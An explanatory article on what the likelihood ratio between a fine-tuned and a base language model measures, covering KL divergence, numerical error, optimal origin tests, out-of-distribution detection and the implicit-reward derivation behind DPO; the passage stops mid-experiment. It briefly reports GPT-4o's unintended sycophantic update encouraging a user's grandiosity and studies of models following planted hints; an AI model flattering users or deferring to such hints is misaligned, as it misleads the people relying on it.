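# What the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned and a base language model measures

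## How the ratio is computed from two models

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two phases. They first train a base model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it with further training to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems. Both the base model and the fine-tuned model assign a probability to any passage. The likelihood ratio is the passage's probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the base model, so it measures how much more or less probable fine-tuning made the passage. Researchers have used this ratio as a reward in further training, to detect unfamiliar text and to find out what fine-tuning changed.

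### The probability of a whole response

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a number for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until it picks the marker that ends the response.

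Scoring an existing text needs the same probabilities but no picking. At each position the program looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, and the product of these numbers is the probability of the whole response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write out this product with a last factor that is easy to forget, the probability of stopping where the text stops. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y1 to yn, the tuned model's probability T is

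T(y | x) = T(y1 | x) × T(y2 | x, y1) × … × T(yn | x, y1 … yn−1) × T(end | x, y)

The prompt enters only as context. Its own probability plays no part.

The product of many token probabilities quickly becomes very small. If each of 500 tokens had probability one half, the product would start with 150 zeros after the decimal point. Using logarithms avoids this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The natural logarithm of one half is about −0.693, and 500 of those add up to about −347.

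### What separates a base from a tuned model

A base model continues text. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook The RLHF Book, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and keep training the model to predict the next token, but now only in the responses. They also wrap each message in special markers that show whose turn it is. After this stage, the model answers the question about France by naming Paris.

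Preference training works from comparisons. A person or a program looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. In the classic version developers then fit an explicit reward model, a language model with an added output that gives a single score. The fitting relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 to connect scores with choices. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

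P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

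Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the separate reward model, using a multiple of the language model's own log-ratio as the score. Its derivation explains why this is legitimate. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the two approaches can share the same data, loss function and starting model, and differ only in how they compute the score.

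In reinforcement learning the model generates responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer can be an explicit reward model. It can also be an ordinary program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, which is the variety that Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, deals with. Pushed too far against an imperfect scorer, a model can end up producing nonsense. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of some earlier version. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, state the goal as maximising

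average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

where the constant β sets the strength of the penalty and KL stands for the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two models are.

Actual training pipelines are messier than this sequence. The Olmo 3 models are a useful example because the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of their development. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the smaller of the two "thinking" models went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. But the developers had already mixed instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so even the base model doesn't reflect web text alone. They also dropped the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning, which they describe as common practice.

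When developers do keep a penalty, the reference model is most often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, not the base model, according to the RLHF Book. Anyone who reports a ratio therefore has to specify which model is in the denominator. Sometimes the base model isn't available. For example, Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, had no released base model when Ettinger and colleagues wrote their paper.

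### One response, token by token

Write B for the base model's probability. The log-ratio of a response is

ln T(y | x) − ln B(y | x)

Both logarithms are sums over the same tokens, so their difference is a sum too. Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the base model. Suppose the prompt is again "What is the capital of France?" and the response to score is "The capital is Paris." The probabilities in this example are invented.

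| Token | Base model | Tuned model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.079 |
| capital | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.693 |
| is | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.386 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.022 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.470 |
| end marker | 0.02 | 0.80 | +3.689 |
| Whole response | 0.000027 | 0.0071 | +5.567 |

Fine-tuning made this response e^5.567, or about 262, times more probable. The opening word became more probable because the base model gave much of its probability to further questions. The word "is" became less probable because the tuned model in this example tends to continue with "of France" at that point. "Paris" is the only word that carries the answer, but it contributes almost nothing to the log-ratio because both models give it about the same probability. Two thirds of the total log-ratio comes from the end marker, because the base model would nearly always have continued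 writing.

Suppose "Lyon" replaces "Paris" and nothing else changes. "Lyon" has a probability of 0.002 under the base model and 0.001 under the tuned one, so the token's contribution drops to −0.693 and the total to 4.852. Fine-tuning has made this false sentence 128 times as probable, though the tuned model would still write it only about once in 130,000 attempts. A sentence can therefore have a high log-ratio and still be improbable and false. The true and false sentences both have large positive totals, which differ by 0.715.

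Log-ratios also add up across training stages. When developers release each intermediate version, the log-ratio of the final model over the base model can be split into a sum of three log-ratios: supervised fine-tuning over base, DPO over supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning over DPO. Such releases also allow other comparisons. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and traced the change in their answers to supervised fine-tuning in the two models with such releases.

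### The average log-ratio

The KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is the average log-ratio over responses that the tuned model itself generates:

KL(T ‖ B) = average of ln T(y | x) − ln B(y | x), for y drawn from T

A single response can have a negative log-ratio, as Amini and colleagues point out, but the true average over the tuned model's responses cannot be negative. The average depends heavily on which model supplies the responses. If the last position in the table is treated as a choice between stopping and continuing, stopping has a log-ratio of 3.689. Continuing has probability 0.20 under the tuned model and 0.98 under the base model, so its log-ratio is −1.589. The average is 2.63 when weighted by the tuned model, which stops 80 per cent of the time, and −1.48 when weighted by the base model, which stops 2 per cent of the time.

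Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two such models over whole responses, because the sum runs over infinitely many possible texts. Instead, people estimate it by generating a limited number of responses and averaging their log-ratios. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and can even be negative if the sample is unlucky. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by replacing the log-ratio of each sampled token with the average log-ratio over the entire vocabulary at that position. This gave much steadier estimates when they compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a version fine-tuned towards positive film reviews.

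### Where error can enter

The KL divergence is an estimate, but the log-ratio of a single response is calculated directly from the two models and the sequence of tokens, so two people who calculate it correctly will get the same result.

Computing the ratio accurately takes care because computers round numbers, and the sum of rounded numbers depends on the order of addition. Even the number of texts in a batch can alter a result, as *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains. Software for generating text quickly is also implemented differently from software for training models. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two on the same model and input. The average difference in token probabilities was small, but for a few extreme tokens it reached 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token a probability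 near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

These differences accumulate over a long response. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) in effect measured the log-ratio of a model to itself, which should always be zero, using one program for the numerator and another for the denominator. In BF16, a common number format, the log-ratio drifted further from zero as responses grew longer. In FP16, which is more precise, the drift was about 24 times smaller. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add that some settings change the probabilities a generation program reports, and that converting tokens to text and back can produce a different token sequence. Running the same token sequence through both models, in the same software and at the same precision, avoids these problems.

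The same text can also be split into tokens in more than one way. The string "cab" could be one token, or "ca" and "b", or three single letters, and its probability is the sum over all the possible splits. Standard practice scores only the default split, which gives an exact log-ratio for that token sequence but an approximate one for the text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the resulting error for GPT-2 and for BLOOM, a multilingual model. In most cases the log-probability was off by less than 0.5 per cent, though for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches it was off by 2 per cent. A log-ratio is a small difference between two large numbers, so an error of half a per cent in each could matter if the two errors didn't cancel. Chirkova and colleagues did not compare a base model with its tuned version, so their results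 don't show how large this effect is.

More serious errors arise when someone treats the log-ratio as something other than a log-ratio, which the arithmetic doesn't prevent. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) took base models from two unrelated families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and interpreted the difference in their log-probabilities as the reward that would turn one into the other. This makes sense as a way to compare the two families, but the number is a reward only by interpretation, since nobody ever trained a model on it.

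People have used the likelihood ratio between a tuned model and its base to estimate three different quantities. One is the ratio of two data distributions. If the base model perfectly matched the mix of text on the web, and the tuned model perfectly matched a collection of medical notes, the likelihood ratio of a passage would be its density ratio, the number of times more frequent it is in the notes than on the web. Real models fit their data imperfectly, and a model that has also gone through preference training or reinforcement learning no longer imitates any collection of text.

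Others want to recover the reward used in training. If developers trained with a KL penalty of weight β, and training reached the optimum, then β times the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model equals the reward, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Researchers call this product the implicit reward. These conditions are hard to meet. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, and a ratio over its base model would also include the effect of training on demonstrations.

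The most ambitious reading of the log-ratio, as a measure of what people intended the model to do, requires the reward or the preference data to have captured that intention. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering, which the company had not intended. In an example from the RLHF Book, the model warmly encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Sometimes the data contain no human judgement of the responses. For the DPO stage of the Olmo 3 thinking models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. A log-ratio that reproduced those preferences perfectly would measure which of the two models wrote a text.

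## The ratio as a test of where a text came from

The interpretation that needs the fewest assumptions is that the ratio is evidence of which model generated a text. Suppose someone knows that either the tuned model or the base model generated a text and wants to work out which. If the text is 262 times as probable under the tuned model, that is strong evidence that the tuned model generated it. Statisticians have known since 1933 that no other calculation on the text can distinguish between the two sources better.

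### The best test between two known sources

A test is any rule that sorts texts into "tuned" and "base". It can raise a false alarm, by attributing a base-model text to the tuned model, or it can miss a text that the tuned model did write. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved, concerns the trade-off between these errors. Whatever rate of false alarms one is prepared to accept, the rule with the fewest misses is

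answer "tuned" when T(y | x) / B(y | x) > k

where the accepted rate of false alarms determines the threshold k.

A test can be described by the list of texts it labels "tuned". Adding a text y to the list raises the false-alarm rate by B(y | x) and the detection rate by T(y | x), so the ratio T(y | x)/B(y | x) is the detection gained per unit of false alarm. To detect as much as possible within a fixed limit on false alarms, the tester should therefore add texts in descending order of ratio until reaching the limit.

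How one weighs the two errors affects the threshold but not the ranking of texts. Researchers often score a ranking by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from one source ranks above a randomly chosen text from the other. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly backward one gives 0. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out that the lemma implies the likelihood ratio also has the highest possible AUROC.

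The odds that the tuned model wrote a text are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If both models were equally likely to have written "The capital is Paris.", a ratio of 262 makes the probability that the tuned model wrote it 99.6 per cent. If only one text in a thousand comes from the tuned model, the probability is 21 per cent with the same ratio. The false sentence about Lyon, with a ratio of 128, is also strong evidence for the tuned model.

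The ratio test is optimal only if it uses the exact probabilities of both sources and the text came from one of them. If the text came from a third source, the ratio still shows which of the two fits better, but both may fit badly. Even the optimal test can perform poorly when the two sources are nearly alike. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) give a limit in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*. When both sources are equally likely, the chance of a correct answer exceeds one half by at most √(KL/8), where KL is the divergence between them. At a divergence of 0.08, no test can be right more than 60 per cent of the time.

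### From two models to two collections of text

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to any two models, however they were trained, as long as the text is an ordinary sample from one of them. Most users, though, want to know whether a text resembles the tuning data. Using the ratio for that takes a further step, which supervised training can justify.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to make its training texts as probable as possible. Let P be the distribution those texts came from. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity:

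average of ln T(y) over texts from P = −KL(P ‖ T) − H(P)

H(P) is the entropy of P, a measure of how varied and unpredictable its texts are. Training can't change it, so the only way to raise the left-hand side is to reduce the divergence between P and the model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, T would equal P. The tuned model therefore estimates how often each text occurs in the source of the tuning data, and the base model estimates the same for the much broader mix it was trained on. Both estimates have errors, but to the extent that they are good, a high ratio indicates text that is typical of the tuning data and unusual elsewhere. A phrase like "thank you very much" may be frequent in both sources and so have a ratio near one.

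### Why the tuned model's probability is not enough

The test needs the base model because the tuned model's probability alone is not a reliable sign of whether a text resembles its training data. Researchers tried using likelihood alone for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data, and it failed. Image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

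Zhang and Wischik show that even a perfect model of the training data can assign higher likelihood, on average, to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. Suppose both kinds of data follow bell curves with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the training data and 0.1 for the unfamiliar data. Under the correct model of the training data, the average log-density is −1.42 for the familiar data and −0.92 for the unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar data score higher because they are all close to the peak of the model's curve, while many of the familiar points are farther away, where the density is lower.

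The identity above gives the general reason. For texts from any other distribution Q, the average log-probability is −KL(Q ‖ T) − H(Q), so simple, repetitive material can score well merely because its entropy is low. When Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem subtract the same expression for a second model, the entropy cancels:

average log-ratio over texts from Q = KL(Q ‖ B) − KL(Q ‖ T)

What remains is a comparison of distances. The average is positive if Q is closer to the tuned model than to the base model.

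For images and other continuous data, an additional problem is that densities depend on how the data are represented, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) explain in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Recording brightness on a different scale, for instance, changes the densities and can change their order. It doesn't change the ratio of two models' densities for the same image, because both are multiplied by the same conversion factor, which cancels.

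### The base model as a stand-in for everything else

The lemma requires a second distribution, but nobody knows the distribution of all the unfamiliar text a system might meet. Zhang and Wischik therefore call for a proxy that reflects what one expects that text to be like. Using probability alone amounts to choosing a uniform proxy, in which every string of characters is equally likely. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a bad description of human language and that a base model is a better one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on one kind of text and tested whether the ratio could detect another kind.

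In the "far" tests, the other texts came from a completely different data set. In the "near" tests, they came from categories of the same data set that were left out of the tuning, such as weather and restaurant requests to a voice assistant. For spam, the researchers tuned only on legitimate messages. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Tuning texts | Texts to pick out | Probability alone | Ratio |
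|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS (assistant requests) | Two omitted types of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | Out-of-scope requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron (legitimate emails) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SMS (legitimate messages) | Spam messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

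The 0.008 means that in more than 99 per cent of pairs the film-review sentence had a higher probability than the newsgroup post, the reverse of what a detector needs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length. A 20-token sentence with a probability of 0.1 per token has a log-probability of −46, while a 300-token post has a log-probability of −483 even with a higher probability of 0.2 per token.

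Length may have helped the ratio in this test, since the log-ratio is also a sum over tokens. If tuning doubles the probability of every token in newsgroup posts, the log-ratio is 208 for a post of 300 tokens and only 14 for one of 20. The perfect score against SST-2 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and an older method based on a smaller model's internal representations also reached 1.000. The near tests are more informative because all the requests are short. The ratio beat probability alone on these too, though on CLINC150 a method that used the category labels did considerably better, at 0.982.

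A base model represents unfamiliar text well only if that text is ordinary language, which is why the ratio fails on SMS spam. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Both models assign the misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels out the feature that distinguishes spam. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the base model with a second model tuned on spam, the AUROC rose from 0.866 to 1.000.

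### Questions outside a model's subject

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the ratio could be used to detect questions outside a specialised model's subject, so that a system could decline them. One model, MetaMath, was a version of Llama 2 tuned on mathematics problems. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated that 60 per cent of the states have them and gave 30 as its final answer.

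They tried the ratio on the question, on the model's own answer without the question, and on that answer given the question. The AUROCs below measure how well each ratio separates each model's own subject from BoolQ, a set of general yes-or-no questions.

| Model (questions in its subject) | Question | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (MATH) | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
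| Law model (CaseHOLD) | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Medical model (PubMedQA) | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.352 |

Each column has the best score once. Zhang and colleagues favour using the answer alone, which gave the steadiest results across their tests, though the answer given the question worked better for MetaMath. They attribute the poor results for questions to the questions being short. But if short questions merely carried too little information, the AUROC would be near 0.5, and 0.130 is a strong signal in the wrong direction. A likelier cause is that developers commonly train only on the answers. In that case, the training did not fit the model's probabilities for questions to how often such questions occur.

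The lemma does not help with the ratio of an answer given its question, because the tuned model wrote every answer and so their origin is already known. The average of this log-ratio over many answers to one question is the KL divergence between the two models at that question. It measures how much tuning changed the model's behaviour there. That change may be largest on the subject the model was tuned on, as with MetaMath, or it may be smallest there.

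### Selecting training data and detecting machine-written text

The same comparison was in use long before chatbots. *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Moore and Lewis, 2010) used it to select sentences from a large news archive to train a language model for European Parliament debates. Each sentence was scored by the log-ratio of its probability under a model of the debates to its probability under a model of the news, and the best-scoring sentences were used for training. The results were measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training on the whole archive gave a perplexity of 135. Selecting by probability under the debate model alone gave 124 at best, and selecting by the ratio gave 101 with less than 7 per cent of the archive.

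This worked only when the log-ratio was divided by the number of words. The undivided log-ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, so selecting by it yielded almost only very short sentences, and the results were no better than with random selection. Most news sentences are unlike parliamentary debate, and each additional word adds evidence against them, so the shortest ones score highest. That ranking is correct as a test of origin, because a three-word sentence gives little evidence that it didn't come from a parliament, but it isn't a useful way to collect training data.

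The method is still in use. *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) includes it among three ways of choosing examples from other areas of regulation. *CoLoR-Filter* (2024) applies the idea with a base model and a copy fine-tuned on the target task, and training on the data it selected gave better results than training on eight times as much randomly chosen data.

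The ratio can also be used to detect machine-written text. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, took the log-ratio of a small instruction-tuned Llama model to its base, with no prompt, and flagged texts with high values. This method averaged 91.8 out of 100 on a benchmark of human and machine texts, compared with 77.5 for the tuned model's log-probability alone. The machine texts came from other models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so the ratio was responding to something that assistants share. Liu and colleagues justify the method by reading the ratio as a reward, but their own comparison weakens that justification, because two reward models built to judge answers scored only 38 and 49. The result also depends on the pair of models. The same method scored 77 with Gemma 2 and 70 with one of the Qwen pairs. Human writing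 that an AI had polished was harder to tell from machine text.

A high ratio can also mean that a model was trained on a text, not that it wrote it. Koike and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the same test is best for detecting both training data and machine-written text. Suppose a model reproduces its training data so exactly that a text occurring k times among N has probability k/N, and let q be the text's true frequency in human writing. Finding k copies is then k/(Nq) times as likely if someone deliberately included the text as if all N were random draws, and k/(Nq) is also the model's probability divided by the true one. In practice, nobody has the true distribution of human writing, and trained models rarely come close to reproducing their data this exactly. Still, when Koike and colleagues tried seven methods for detecting training data and five for detecting machine-written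 text on both tasks, the methods that did well at one tended to do well at the other.

### Cookbooks, capitals and kindness

Three imaginary models help to show what one may conclude from a high ratio when the tuning has worked perfectly.

Suppose developers tune a model on cookbooks, and a recipe for lentil soup has a log-ratio of 40. The text is far more typical of cookbooks than of the base model's data, but it may still come from a third source, such as a food blog. The log-ratio also doesn't show whether the recipe is good. Changing a teaspoon of salt to a cup would ruin the soup, but it alters only one word, and the log-ratio might fall by a few points and remain very high. If the cookbook editors tested their recipes, text that resembles cookbooks will describe edible food more often than other text about cooking does, but one would have to learn about the testing from another source.

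Suppose the tuning data cover the same subjects as the base model's data, in the same proportions, but entirely in capitals. If one in a thousand of the base model's texts is in capitals, regardless of subject, then every text in capitals has a ratio of exactly 1,000, whatever its form, subject or truth. The log-ratio is 6.9 regardless of the text's length, because after a few words in capitals the base model assigns a high probability to more of them, so later words add almost nothing. Zhang and Wischik suggest defining the "semantics" of a data set as the features that its stand-in lacks, which would make capital letters the semantics of this data set.

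Finally, suppose developers tune a model on kind replies that also happen to be long. Say that 80 per cent of the tuning replies are kind and 90 per cent are long, while for the base model the figures are 40 and 30 per cent. If kindness and length are independent within each source, and the replies differ in no other way, the ratios are:

| | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | 6.0 | 0.29 |
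| Unkind | 1.0 | 0.05 |

In this example, a long unkind reply has a higher ratio than a short kind one. That is correct for a test of origin, because length is also evidence of which source a reply came from, and here it is stronger evidence than kindness. Calling the ratio a score for kindness would require a further argument about what the training rewarded. Comparing replies of equal length comes closer to measuring kindness, and among those a kind reply has six times the ratio of an unkind one. This works here because the replies differ only in length and kindness. Real kind replies may also contain more apologies, questions and exclamation marks, and the ratio would reflect those too.

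## When the ratio equals a reward

Reading a log-ratio as a score for kindness, or any other quality, requires an argument about what the training rewarded. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a short algebraic derivation provides that argument. It shows that when training reaches its optimum, the implicit reward equals the real one up to a constant for each prompt. DPO is based on this result. The algebra is certain, but real training may not meet its conditions, and even when it does, how much the result means is debatable.

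### Solving for the best model

Take a single prompt x. Write r(x, y) for the reward of a response y, T(y | x) for its probability under the tuned model and ref(y | x) for its probability under the reference model. Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, training should maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × ln [T(y | x) / ref(y | x)], for y drawn from T

Without the penalty, the best model would always give the highest-scoring response. The penalty makes that costly if the reference model rarely gives it.

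To find the best compromise, write the reward as β × ln e^(r(x, y)/β) and move it inside the logarithm. The quantity to maximise becomes

−β × average of ln [T(y | x) / (ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β))], for y drawn from T

The denominator is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all responses these products don't add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum is

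Z(x) = sum over all y of ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing each product by it gives a proper distribution:

T*(y | x) = ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of T*, the quantity to maximise is

β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(T ‖ T*)

Z(x) doesn't depend on the tuned model, so training can only affect the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best tuned model is therefore T* and no other. Taking the logarithm of its formula and rearranging gives the reward:

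r(x, y) = β × ln [T*(y | x) / ref(y | x)] + β × ln Z(x)

Suppose a reference model can give only three answers to "What is the capital of France?", and a wrong answer scores 0 points, a hesitant correct answer 1 and a confident correct answer 2. With β = 1, the best tuned model is as follows.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Reference × e^reward | Tuned | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon. | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
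| Paris? | 1 | 0.3 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| Paris. | 2 | 0.2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | +0.973 |
| Sum | | 1 | 2.793 | 1 | |

The tuned model has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net of 1.03. An unchanged reference model would have an average reward of 0.70 and no penalty. A model that always answered "Paris." would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39.

### Differences, levels and scale

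The log-ratios in the table are one point apart, like the rewards, but each is lower than its reward by ln Z(x), which is 1.027 here. So "Paris?" has a slightly negative log-ratio even though its reward is positive.

This shift makes it unsafe to compare log-ratios across prompts. If the scorer had added ten points to every answer, the best tuned model and all the log-ratios would be the same. If every response to some other prompt scored 5 points, the best tuned model would match the reference model on that prompt, and each response would have a log-ratio of zero. "Paris." would then appear better than all of them, although it scored only 2 points. The shift also depends on how good the reference model already was. If it had answered "Paris." 80 per cent of the time and split the rest equally, the log-ratio of "Paris." would be 0.16 instead of 0.97, for the same 2 points. Ranking answers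 to different questions by their log-ratios therefore partly ranks the questions by how much the reference model could improve on them.

The log-ratio can't be positive for every response to a prompt. The tuned model's probabilities add up to one, as do the reference model's, so if some responses gained probability, others lost it. An implicit reward therefore can't be used to show that every response to a prompt was good.

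The scale of the rewards is uncertain too. Rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10 produce the same tuned model as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1. Without knowing β, one can recover the order of the responses to a prompt and the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards, but not the absolute sizes of those gaps.

### How DPO uses the formula

The unknown shift is harmless when the data consist of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and both responses to a prompt have the same β × ln Z(x). It cancels, which is fortunate, because computing Z(x) for a real model would mean summing over every possible text. Write w for the preferred response and l for the rejected one. The margin is

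m = β × ln [T(w | x) / ref(w | x)] − β × ln [T(l | x) / ref(l | x)]

and the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that chance, averaged over all the recorded comparisons.

Training usually starts with the tuned model as a copy of the reference model, so all margins are zero, every predicted chance is 50 per cent and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with a strength proportional to 1 / (1 + e^m), where m is the margin. This factor is 0.88 for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2 points and 0.12 for one that it ranks correctly by 2 points.

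If people choose between the three answers about France according to their rewards, they prefer "Paris." to "Lyon." 88 per cent of the time. The loss is then lowest when the margin between these two answers is 2, as in the table. DPO therefore aims for the same model as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but without generating any responses. The constant β determines how far the probabilities have to move. For a margin of 2, the two log-ratios must differ by 2 when β = 1 and by 20 when β = 0.1. A difference of 20 means that training has to change the relative probability of the two answers by a factor of about 485 million.

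DPO trains the margin directly, so the margin can be read as a reward without assuming that a reinforcement-learning run reached its optimum. This reading still requires that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the comparisons used in training cover the kinds of responses being scored.

### Conditions that training has to meet

The formula holds only for the reference model used in the penalty. A log-ratio over the base model also includes the effect of earlier training stages, which can outweigh the reward. Suppose the reference model in the table came from a base model that answered "Lyon." 10 per cent of the time, "Paris?" 30 per cent and "Paris." 60 per cent. In that case, supervised fine-tuning made the answers worse, and reinforcement learning only partly corrected them. The log-ratios over the base model are +0.58 for "Lyon.", −0.03 for "Paris?" and −0.13 for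 "Paris.", which is the opposite order to the rewards.

People often have to use the base model anyway, because developers rarely release the versions in between. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), Oh, Li and colleagues used log-ratios to score the actions of AI agents, with the base model as the denominator for four of their five model families. They also trained their own model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, so that they knew the true reference. Choosing among 128 attempts by the ratio to that reference found a successful attempt for every test puzzle. Choosing by the ratio to the base model did only 4.1 percentage points better than choosing at random.

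Some models are trained without a KL penalty (β = 0). The optimum is then to give only top-scoring responses, and how close a model gets to it depends on when training stops. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward flux" for the average log-ratio of answers that a program has verified as correct, although some of its training runs had no KL penalty. In those runs the number still measures how much more probable the correct answers became, but the formula doesn't justify calling it a reward.

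Many reinforcement-learning methods keep updates small by clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than a set fraction ε, such as 20 per cent, in one round of updates. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping can replace the KL penalty. They prove that if the ratio of every token's probability to its reference probability stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL divergence at each position is at most about ε²/2. This bound limits the size of the change, but the reward formula also requires the change to have a particular shape.

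In the France example, if no probability may move by more than 20 per cent, the highest average reward comes from lowering "Lyon." from 0.5 to 0.4 and raising "Paris?" to 0.36 and "Paris." to 0.24. The KL divergence is 0.02, which agrees with the proof. But "Paris?" and "Paris." now have the same log-ratio, 0.18, although one is worth twice as many points as the other. Maximizing reward under this limit moves every response's probability as far as the limit allows, so the log-ratio no longer reflects how good each response is. In practice, clipping doesn't limit the total change, because each round measures change from the model at the start of that round. Ten rounds that each raise a token's probability by 20 per cent multiply it by 6.2.

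Even with a penalty towards the right model, training may stop before it reaches the optimum. The log-ratios can then be in the wrong order as well as too small, because in ordinary reinforcement learning a response that the model rarely gives has little influence on the updates. Suppose the reference model answers "Paris?" 70 per cent of the time, "Lyon." 29 per cent and "Paris." 1 per cent, and the model has one adjustable number for each answer. "Paris." has the highest reward, but the first small training step makes it less probable and makes "Paris?" more probable. "Paris." catches up only later, so log-ratios taken early in training would rank "Paris?" above "Paris."

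Oh and colleagues assume that public models are close to their optimum, but admit that this is "barely falsifiable" because developers seldom publish the full details of their training. A better test is to train a model on a known reward. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, while studying why language models follow hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)".

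They built a small model and 800 artificial questions, each with four possible answers. In the first phase, the model learned to match set probabilities for the answers, with and without hints. In the second, it received a reward of 1 for choosing the hinted answer and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty (β = 0.6) for diverging from a frozen copy saved at the end of the first phase. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the combined probability of the other answers. For this reward, the formula predicts that the log-odds of the hinted answer will rise by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. An answer that started at 25 per cent should end at 64 per cent, and the other answers should keep the same proportions to one another.

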